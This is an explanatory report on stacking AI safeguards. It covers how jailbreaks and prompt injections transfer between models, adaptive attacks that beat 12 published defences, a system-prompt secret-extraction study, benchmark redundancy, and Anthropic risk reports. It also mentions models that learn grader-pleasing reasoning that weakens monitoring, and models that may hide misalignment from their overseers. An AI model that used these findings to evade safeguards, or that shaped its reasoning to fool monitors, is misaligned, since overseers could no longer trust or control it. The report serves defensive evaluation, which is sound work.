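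Any change to the input changes both networks' outputs by the same amount, so input attacks work equally well on both. But if an attacker adds δ directly to the representation, the first output changes by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). For a random rotation Q and the δ of a given size that most affects the first network, the second change is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times the first change, where H is the number of entries in the representation. With 4,096 entries, the standard deviation is about 1.6% of the first change.

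Two safeguards can behave identically while their internal representations look unrelated. Comparing refusal directions could therefore make equivalent safeguards look different if the models didn't start from the same base. The measure used by Angell and colleagues avoids this error, because rotating all the representations doesn't change which prompts are closest to one another.

The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Attacks on internal representations rarely transferred between independently developed language models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model with different amounts and kinds of further training. Text attacks made for two models that can also read images worked on up to 100% of requests to some other models, but on no requests to others. Gupta and colleagues caution that their attacks on language models' representations were unstable, and that real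 networks differ by more than a rotation.

Customers of an online service can usually attack a model only through its input, and attacks of this kind can transfer from one defence to another. People who download an open model can also change its internals, and an attack that works on one fine-tuned version may work on the others. Two safeguards fine-tuned from the same open model are therefore poor choices for independent layers.

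Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers outside the main model, partly because developers can audit and upgrade them separately. But a guard model fine-tuned from the main model may fail to recognise the same disguised request, though neither study tested this. A guard model gives a verdict instead of an answer, so a prompt that makes the main model comply won't necessarily get past the guard model.

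Defences can transfer between models too. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tested a simple one that places an example of an attack and a refusal before each prompt. The researchers chose the best example for each of 23 models and tried these examples on other models. Using the example from the model that behaved most similarly worked better than using one from a model by the same provider. Three of the 23 examples gave 93% or 99% of the benefit of choosing the closest match among all 23, depending on how the researchers graded the answers. Counting the examples as 23 different defences would therefore considerably overstate how much they vary.

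### Twelve defences and one kind of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences belong to four families:

- Three prompting defences add instructions or mark which text the model should trust.
- Three training defences train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four filters use a separate detector to screen text.
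- Two secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. For the three prompting defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it. They did not say this about the other nine.

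The table gives the success rates of their automated search for prompt injections that hijack an agent. MetaSecAlign, in the last column, is a version of Llama-3.3 70B with one of the training defences built in.

| Added defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 99% | 47% | 99% | 99% |
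| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 95% | 69% | 100% | 99% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| MELON (secret knowledge) | 89% | 71% | 95% | 84% |

The prompting defences made almost no difference on three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because results varied a lot between runs of the search. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate on every model, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

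Every row of the last column except the first describes a stack of two defences, so comparing that column with the Llama column shows how much coverage the training added. The training stopped another 11% of attacks when combined with MELON, and no additional attacks when combined with PIGuard. It looked much more effective against a fixed attack on the model alone, where it cut the success rate from 35% to 5%. The training did slow the search, raising the median number of attempts before the first success from 14 to 37 when there was no other defence.

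The same team beat all 12 defences, but this doesn't show that the defences are really one. The team used the same search method each time to find a new attack tailored to each defence, which shows only that none of the defences withstands an attacker who adapts to it. A single attack that beat all 12 would show that they share a weakness.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence separately, with a method they expected to suit it. For eight of the defences they used automated search and human attackers, and for the other four they trained a language model to write attacks. These methods produced new text for each target, so the success rates aren't evidence that any one text would beat all 12.

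If a single prompt beats several filters, stacking them won't stop it. If each filter takes a different prompt to beat, the attacker needs a new prompt that beats them all at once. Attacking the filters separately doesn't show whether such a prompt exists, as the experiment with seven safeguards showed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that stacking filters solves the problem, because their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails.

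The sample of 12 defences also left out those that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the test scenarios, an injection could not succeed against such a defence, because the text arrives too late to change the plan. These defences suit only some tasks, but leaving them out means that the finding that all 12 failed does not cover every known kind of defence.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the four families share a failure mode. In its view, all four decide whether a text looks or behaves like a known injection, and none checks whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. An attacker can therefore keep the same goal and reword the text. However, the paper's examples use a different rewording against each family, so although the four count as one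 by failure mode, they could still differ in which attacks beat them.

Their measurements support the worry that static tests understate how often attacks succeed, but may exaggerate the gap. On one small model, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. However, the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive one from 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable, so the choice of cases could explain part of the rise. He and colleagues also trained a model to check its actions against the user's task, and each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. If other attackers get similar results, that would be a reason to count this kind of check separately from the four families.

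### The filter that held

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between defences. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The researchers put three secrets, such as a database access code, into the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second language model tried to extract them in up to 500 rounds of ten attempts, revising its approach after each round.

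| Configuration | Round of near-complete disclosure |
|---|---|
| no defence | 9 |
| screening of the user's messages | 39 |
| instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| markers around the user's text | 84 |
| instructions that rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| security rules before and after the rest of the prompt | 277 |
| all of these defences together | none in 500 rounds |
| output filter | none in 500 rounds |
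| all of these defences and the output filter | none in 500 rounds |

Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. In repeated runs, the researchers' scoring detected no leaks from either configuration with the filter. They conclude that program code, not the model under attack, should enforce security boundaries.

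But the filter only had to find exact copies of text that the developers already knew, and the researchers counted only exact copies as leaks. An answer that revealed a secret in encoded or reworded form would have passed the filter and been scored as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The attacker used the same scores to decide which attempts to develop further, so it was not steered towards such leaks. The filter's perfect record therefore shows that it blocks exact copies but doesn't establish that the secrets were safe.

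Most harmful output has no such list of exact strings. There are countless ways to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a filter that searched for particular sentences would miss nearly all of them. Writing a defence in code is not enough to make it robust either. The screening of users' messages combined fixed rules in code with a language model, and it broke sooner than any other defence because attackers can phrase a request in endless ways. The output filter did better because it had a short, known list to check and was independent of the model.

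The results are also evidence against treating the five weaker defences as one. The search method extracted the secrets from each of them alone within 277 rounds. In a 500-round run against all five combined, without the output filter, the same method never extracted a complete secret. Only 23 of its 5,000 attempts extracted anything, and at most small fragments.

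## What does research on redundant benchmarks teach about counting mitigations?

An auditor who has tested many mitigations against many attacks still has to decide which mitigations to group together. Researchers who study AI benchmarks have a similar problem. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and there are now hundreds meant to measure some aspect of safety. If two benchmarks always rank models in the same order, the second may give a developer no further help in choosing a model, even if it has a different name.

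### Traits and methods

Psychologists use two checks on whether a test measures what it is named for. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test needs both. A test can be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. The first check can reveal a jingle fallacy (one name for different things), and the second can reveal a jangle fallacy (different names for one thing).

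Every test combines a trait, such as honesty, with a method, such as ratings by classmates, and two tests may correlate because they share either. To separate the two influences, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in one matrix. Campbell and Fiske looked for four things in it:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate well above zero.
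- They correlate more than measures that share neither trait nor method.
- They also correlate more than measures of different traits by the same method.
- The traits have the same pattern of relationships under every method.

Many published tests did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of each child more than either trait. The word-association test was also unreliable, which would weaken its correlation with any other measure.

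Social intelligence is the classic case of a trait that failed the discriminant check. A 1936 study compared a test of social intelligence with a test of "mental alertness". The sense-of-humour part of the social intelligence test correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension part of the alertness test, but at only 0.30 and 0.31 with two other parts of the social intelligence test. Campbell and Fiske concluded that these results completely failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

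They also pointed out that convergence is easier to show than discrimination. Agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to show convergence, but no study can show that a trait differs from every other trait, only from the ones it measured. Similarly, a guard model whose misses differ from those of three others may still duplicate a fourth.

### Fifty-six benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped 17 of the benchmarks under four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. They grouped the other 39 under seven safety concepts: refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, detection of unsafe content, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour.

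They dropped eight benchmarks, which left 48. On four of the eight, the best models scored hardly better than the median one. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model answered in the required format. The instructions for one of these were to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

For every pair of benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the models. The correlation is 1 if the benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

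With summarisation left out, two benchmarks labelled as testing the same capability correlated no more strongly, on average, than two labelled as testing different ones. Safety benchmarks for the same concept, by contrast, often disagreed. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of benchmarks for the same capability, and many of the correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were close to zero or negative.

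A ranking uses only total scores, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on 37 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has a hidden trait θ, that each question has a difficulty b, and that:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula to 80% of the answers twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then predicted the other 20% and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two θs predict hardly better than one, the answers give little reason to think that the benchmarks measure different things.

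| Benchmarks in the pair | Average gain in AUC from a second trait |
|---|---|
| both knowledge | 0.002 |
| one reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| both reasoning | 0.016 |
| both for the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| one refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A single trait described a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark at least as well as it described two reasoning benchmarks. Using separate traits improved the fit most for refusal and over-refusal. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so good scores on one go with bad scores on the other (average correlation −0.42). A single trait can't represent an inverse relationship, so the large improvement from using two doesn't mean that refusal and over-refusal are unrelated.

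Safety benchmarks can be well made and still agree only weakly with one another. The Apgar score for newborns adds up five signs that needn't correlate, and "bias" may similarly cover several separate behaviours. If so, a good result on one bias benchmark is only weak evidence that a model will do well on the others.

### Relabelling a bias benchmark

BBQ is a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly.

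Earlier research had linked accuracy on BBQ to reasoning, so Desai and colleagues tested whether "reasoning" would be a better label than "bias". Their statistic, where ρ is the Spearman correlation, is:

relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with benchmarks for the proposed concept − average |ρ| with other benchmarks for the current concept

The statistic was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. A value of 0.15 would result if, for example, BBQ accuracy had an average correlation of 0.50 with reasoning benchmarks and 0.35 with the other bias benchmarks. The interval comes from resampling whole families of models, because related models tend to have similar scores. Since the interval is entirely above zero, the data favour the new label.

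BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. It was the only measure of bias reported at the release of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Improving a model's reasoning could therefore improve its published "bias" result without making the model any less prejudiced.

BBQ accuracy may reflect general ability rather than reasoning in particular, because reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were indistinguishable. The other bias benchmarks also agreed so little with one another that many other groups of benchmarks might have matched BBQ more closely. As a check, Desai and colleagues ran the test on an over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench. The statistics for three capabilities were between −0.62 and −0.52, so the test doesn't classify every safety benchmark as a capability benchmark. But OR-Bench was an easy case, because a statistic of −0.62 is possible only if OR-Bench's average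 correlation with the other over-refusal benchmarks was at least 0.62.

They also tested a fairness benchmark that asks models to guess people's incomes from details such as race, gender and education. It was closer to the knowledge benchmarks than to the other bias benchmarks (0.14, interval 0.05 to 0.24). But its correlation with knowledge was negative, which the formula doesn't show because it uses absolute values. Models that scored higher on knowledge did worse on this benchmark, perhaps because they had learned about real income gaps between groups. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on BBQ because Desai and colleagues chose the hypothesis after seeing the correlations in the same data.

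### Safety scores that track general ability

An earlier paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), tested whether safety benchmarks measure general capability. It combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models and correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. These are about as high as the correlation between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. For a test of sycophancy, the correlation was −0.67, meaning that more capable models tended to be more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

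"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" defines safetywashing as presenting general improvements in ability as progress on safety. The paper advises against guessing which benchmarks have this problem, because even measures with the same purpose can differ. For example, it compares two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of 0.20.

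Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026) found a similar dependence on the metric in benchmarks for agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks they audited, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. They compared 20 models' R-Judge results with the same models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| R-Judge metric | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU |
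|---|---|---|
| F1 | catching unsafe records with few false alarms | 0.76 |
| balanced accuracy | being right about both unsafe and harmless records | 0.71 |
| specificity | recognising harmless records | 0.16 |

Whether R-Judge looks like a capability benchmark therefore depends on the metric. F1, its official metric, also rewards a model for calling every record unsafe. Such a model gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the model would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

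Wang and colleagues also found a correlation that disappeared when they tested more models. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records seemed less safe on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An auditor who compares two safeguards on only seven kinds of attack could easily mistake a chance correlation for a real one.

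### Shared scoring methods

Benchmarks can also agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues looked at bias benchmarks that score race and gender separately. As with the schoolchildren, the method mattered more than the trait. The correlation between race and gender scores from the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between two different benchmarks' scores for the same trait.

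They then tested what predicts the correlation between any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. With three scoring formats (multiple choice, exact match and LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.28 for a shared format and 0.14 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, the coefficients were 0.53 and −0.06. The result hardly changed when they replaced the default judge with another model.

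This evidence is limited because LLM judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so format and concept nearly coincide. Only two kinds of comparison can separate them: a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and the multiple-choice refusal benchmark with any other benchmark. That refusal benchmark behaved more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks, but it is a single case.

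Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used a better design for this question in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They separated the prompts of five harm benchmarks from the scorers, ran 13 open models on all five sets of prompts, and had every scorer rate every answer. The next table shows the share of answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts that each scorer rated unsafe.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Rated unsafe |
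|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | a specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | compliance that violates a usage policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | about 12% |

The answers were identical, so all the variation came from the scorers. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer usually moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation 0.155 compared with 0.099). This was true for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive.

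They also treated kinds of harm as traits and benchmarks as methods. For each of ten kinds of harm, they compared how closely different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models with how closely a single benchmark's rankings agreed across kinds of harm. Agreement between benchmarks was higher for only four of the ten. Of those four, fraud had the widest margin, at 0.84 to 0.81. Privacy fell far short, at 0.29 to 0.69. The test is demanding because a model that refuses to help with fraud will usually refuse to help with malware too. Even so, a developer who says that a mitigation improves privacy should name the benchmark, since another one might rank the same models quite differently.

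### Putting mitigations in the matrix

An auditor can build a similar matrix for mitigations by replacing the benchmarks with mitigations and the models with attacks or harmful cases. The type of safeguard replaces the trait, and anything else that two safeguards might share, such as training data, replaces the method.

Suppose a company trains a guard model and a probe on dataset X and another of each on dataset Y, then records which of 1,000 harmful prompts each of the four misses. The table gives invented failure correlations for three of the pairs.

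| Pair | What they share | φ |
|---|---|---|
| guard model X and guard model Y | type | 0.25 |
| guard model X and probe X | training data | 0.50 |
| guard model X and probe Y | neither | 0.20 |

These safeguards overlap mainly because of their training data, so an auditor who grouped them by type would group them wrongly. In the last row, guard model X and probe Y share neither type nor data, so their φ of 0.20 roughly estimates how much of the correlation in the other rows comes from some prompts being hard for every safeguard. If all the safeguards had been trained on one dataset, the auditor would have seen a φ of 0.50 between a guard model and a probe, and couldn't have told whether the shared data or the hard prompts caused it.

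The relabelling test also applies to mitigations. The alignment detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* came from bioinformatics, but its list of attacks came from existing fixed rules. An auditor could check whether the detector's misses correlate more with those of rule-based filters than with those of other detectors that tolerate rewording. The auditor would need to drop the absolute values from the formula, because two benchmarks with a strong negative correlation may measure the same thing in opposite directions, while two safeguards whose failures correlate negatively tend to catch attacks that the other misses. The auditor would also have to allow for φ having a maximum below 1 when miss rates differ.

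To apply the test with hidden traits, the auditor checks whether one difficulty score per prompt predicts the misses of guard models and probes as well as a separate score for each type. If it does, the same prompts are hard for both types, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If separate scores predict better, each type has its own hard prompts, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. The auditor needs several safeguards of each type because one pass or fail gives too little information to estimate a prompt's difficulty.

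### Where the comparison breaks down

A correlation between two rankings of models doesn't show whether two mitigations fail on the same input. Suppose we test filters A and B on the same 100 role-play prompts, 100 encoded prompts and 100 translated prompts. Each misses 10 of the role-play prompts, 20 of the encoded ones and 30 of the translated ones. The filters rank the three kinds of attack identically, so their rank correlation is 1. But if they miss different prompts within each kind, no prompt gets past both.

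Now suppose filter C misses 30, 20 and 10. Its rank correlation with A is −1, which looks ideal. But if the two filters' misses overlap as much as these counts allow, 10, 20 and 10 prompts get past both, for a total of 40 out of 300. Only 12 would be expected if the filters failed independently. An auditor therefore needs both filters' verdicts on every prompt, because miss rates for each kind of attack can be badly misleading.

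Measures and safeguards also serve different purposes. Researchers want two measures of one trait to agree, because agreement suggests that both are right, whereas a developer who stacks two safeguards wants them to miss different cases.

### Why five good scores may be one piece of evidence

Redundant benchmarks can also make the evidence that a single mitigation works look stronger than it is. Suppose there is an even chance that a new mitigation works, and that a benchmark would show an improvement 90% of the time if it works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. One good result raises the probability that it works from 50% to 75%. Five good results raise it to 99.6% if the benchmarks err independently. If the benchmarks always err together, perhaps because they all use the same LLM judge, five good results leave the probability at 75%.

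Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite research in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A mitigation that only taught a model to apologise before giving harmful help might therefore raise the model's score on every benchmark that uses such a judge.

A high correlation between benchmarks doesn't show that they share errors of this kind, since two accurate measures of the same thing would also correlate. This is why Campbell and Fiske wanted agreement between methods that are as different as possible. The strongest agreement Wang and colleagues found comes fairly close to that standard. After they adjusted for the models' general knowledge, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with safety on a separate set of jailbreak prompts, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The tasks were quite different, although OpenAI models graded both.

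Benchmarks with different judges can still have the same gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks that their designers specified in advance. A mitigation could do well on many of these benchmarks and still fail against an attack that none of them includes.

Benchmarks that are redundant for ranking models may not be redundant for testing a mitigation. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score mostly reflects accuracy in comparisons between models, but may isolate calibration in comparisons between techniques on one model. A developer who wants to know whether a second benchmark adds anything should run the same model on both benchmarks, with and without the mitigation. Scoring the same answers again with a different kind of judge takes little extra work and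 would reveal an improvement that appears only in the first judge's verdicts.

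## How do long lists of mitigations distort safety claims?

Saeri and colleagues describe the 831 mitigations in their database as "distinct", but this only means that each has its own entry. They drew on 13 documents, and the counts they report for each document add up to exactly 831. They seem not to have merged any entries across documents, so a measure that five documents recommend would count five times.

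The total also depends on how finely each document divides its advice. A profile of generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, supplied 203 entries, and a British government paper supplied 170. Together they make up 45% of the database. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supplied only 16, but that doesn't mean the NIST profile describes thirteen times as much protection.

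Even within one document, someone has to decide where one mitigation ends and the next begins. Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to extract the mitigations, but the output sometimes included mitigations that weren't in the document, left some out or combined several into one, so people did the extraction instead.

The 23 subcategories aren't a count of independent protections either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public page for the database, *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, gives examples for each. Human feedback, DPO and AI feedback based on written principles all fall under "model alignment", while an outside test of a model's dangerous abilities could fall under any of three subcategories: risk management, testing and auditing, or third-party access. The examples of "model safety engineering" include input and output filters as well as "defense-in-depth implementations",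 which often include such filters.

The subcategories also contain different kinds of things. Testing and auditing has 127 entries, risk management has 125 and model alignment has 9. A test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. Another 16 entries, including "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", fit no subcategory.

Saeri and colleagues don't present either number as a measure of safety. They note that their taxonomy leaves out how well mitigations work, what they cost and how they interact. In a guide for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative also tells them to keep mitigations separate from evidence of effectiveness. Others misuse the total when they quote it as evidence that the mitigations work.

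The first version of the database, which Saeri and colleagues released in July 2025, had 831 entries, and the public page gave the same number in 2026. But Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) extended the taxonomy to 32 subcategories in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, using media reports of what people and organisations did after AI incidents. One of their four new categories is "Avoidance & Denial", which they say can prolong people's exposure to harm. Their taxonomy records how people respond to incidents, so a longer version needn't contain more protections.

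### Why catalogues reach such different totals

Security catalogues give much lower counts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a list of controls for organisations that build or use AI. Bregkou (2026) reports in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* that the July 2026 version has 247 controls in 18 domains, up from 243 in the previous version.

The research organisation MITRE instead starts from attacks, with one catalogue for attacks on computer systems in general (ATT&CK) and another for attacks on AI (ATLAS). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of ATT&CK has 44 mitigations for company networks. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 32 mitigations for ATLAS as of November 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a joint project with industry added more than 10 mitigations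 and more than 45 attack techniques and sub-techniques in a phase that ended with the April 2026 updates.

| Catalogue | What it counts | Mitigations or controls |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | every entry in 13 documents | 831 |
| AI Controls Matrix | controls for organisations that build or use AI | 247 |
| ATT&CK, company networks | mitigations for 706 attack techniques and sub-techniques | 44 |
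| ATLAS | mitigations for 140 attack techniques and sub-techniques | 32 |

These totals depend more on the catalogues' conventions than on the amount of protection available. ATT&CK, for instance, lists 703 "detection strategies" for company networks separately from its mitigations. Detecting an attack early can reduce its impact, so many of these strategies would probably count as mitigations under Saeri and colleagues' definition. Including all of them would raise the total from 44 to 747.

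Two catalogues can even differ on whether a document contains mitigations at all. The MIT database took 203 entries from the NIST profile. Bregkou, who compares the profile and other frameworks with the AI Controls Matrix, describes the profile as a risk framework rather than a catalogue of controls.

Bregkou also reports how much of the matrix other frameworks cover. The next table shows how many of the matrix's 247 controls each framework covers fully, partly or not at all.

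| Framework | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, from Germany's cybersecurity agency | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

A company that meets both AIC4 and the matrix can advertise two long lists of controls, but at most 37 of the matrix's 247 controls require anything that AIC4 doesn't. For the other 210, a single lock or access rule may satisfy both lists. Adding the lists together is therefore a documented case of overcounting by the implementation criterion.

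The matrix also contains a clear case of relabelling. It includes all the controls in the alliance's older catalogue for cloud computing, and one domain of that catalogue, "Infrastructure & Virtualization Security", is now called "Infrastructure Security". Bregkou notes that the domain's scope and controls are otherwise identical.

A low overlap can be misleading too. AIUC-1 lacks 104 of the matrix's controls, but it deliberately leaves 97 of them, including controls on physical security and staff, to other security standards. Only the remaining 7 are AI-specific controls that the matrix adds. The comparison is also between written requirements, so even a control that no other framework mentions might fail under the same attack as one that they all mention.

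### What goes wrong when someone multiplies the entries

Earlier experiments found that stacked mitigations let through more harm than you would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates. Long lists widen this gap because many of their entries aren't successive barriers to the same harm.

The February 2026 Risk Report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has separate headings for seven mitigations against chemical and biological misuse:

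- classifiers that screen conversations in real time
- monitoring of past conversations
- access controls
- a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the safeguards
- threat intelligence
- rapid response
- security for the model's weights

Suppose one attacker tries to get past the classifiers while another tries to steal the weights and run the model without any classifiers. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%, because the two protections guard different routes and their risks add up. Multiplying the two failure rates would give 0.01%, which is 200 times too low.

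The bug bounty may lead to a better classifier, but it doesn't block requests itself. If bounty reports help cut the classifier's miss rate from 4% to 2%, the 2% already includes the bounty's benefit. An analyst who also gave the bounty its own failure rate would count that benefit twice.

A list can also include safeguards that aren't running. Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026, disclosed that traffic from contractors who give feedback on the company's models had bypassed its biological classifiers because the traffic was labeled for internal use. The gap lasted almost a year and affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the report's most serious matter, though most news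 coverage had led with the company's rating of misalignment risk.

A single label like this could switch off several classifiers at once. Suppose a system has three classifiers that fail independently, and each misses 1% of harmful requests. Together they would miss one in a million. But if mislabelling lets one harmful request in a thousand skip all three, the system misses about one in a thousand. Adding a fourth classifier that the same label switches off would make almost no difference. These numbers are invented, but the gap at Anthropic is documented. The disclosure doesn't show that anyone obtained dangerous help, and Anthropic's main concern was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere.

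An error in training can also weaken monitoring, even though a list of mitigations would normally count the two separately. Anthropic found that the written reasoning of several models had accidentally been visible to the process that graded them during training. This affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5. If a model's reasoning affects its reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes the error substantially damaged this kind of monitoring for Mythos Preview.

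### When several low estimates share an assumption

The August report also has a formal model of the risk that a misaligned AI system causes a catastrophe. It divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that goes unmitigated

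*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the report, explains that Anthropic rates most of these terms in words such as "low" or "very low". Without numbers for those terms, nobody can check the product by multiplication.

According to the essay, the most important claim is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine the methods that developers use to evaluate and control them. Much of the evidence for the low ratings is that Anthropic looked for serious misalignment and didn't find any, which is good evidence only if models can't hide misalignment well. The same claim therefore supports both the low probability that misalignment has gone unnoticed and the low share of harm that would go unmitigated.

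An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the claim is true. If it is true, the probability of serious hidden misalignment is 1%, and the probability that its harm goes unmitigated is 10%. If it is false, those probabilities are 20% and 80%.

| | Claim true | Claim false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hidden misalignment | 1% | 20% | 1.95% |
| Harm goes unmitigated | 10% | 80% | 13.5% |
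| Both | 0.1% | 16% | 0.9% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.26%, but the true chance of both is about 0.9%, more than three times as high. Nearly all the risk comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false. The mathematics is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's hard cases, with a doubtful assumption in place of a difficult input.

Anthropic acknowledges the dependence. Mowshowitz notes that the report lists the claim among its concerns and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Anthropic's arguments pointed to a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" rather than "very low" because of the uncertainty.

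Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic does multiply probabilities, but for the steps of an attack rather than for safeguards. For a new kind of biological weapon, it estimates a 1–10% chance that a given group makes a serious attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successful group's weapon is used. Multiplying the top of each range gives 1 in 500 for one group. The report's high-end total of 1 in 50 per decade would therefore correspond to about ten such groups.

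Anthropic estimates the later probabilities assuming the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them is valid. Mowshowitz objects to the numbers themselves. Groups that expect to succeed are more likely to try, so an AI system that makes success easier also makes attempts more likely. If it doubles both probabilities, the risk quadruples, but an analyst who updated only the probability of success would conclude that the risk had doubled.

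### What developers claim about their layers

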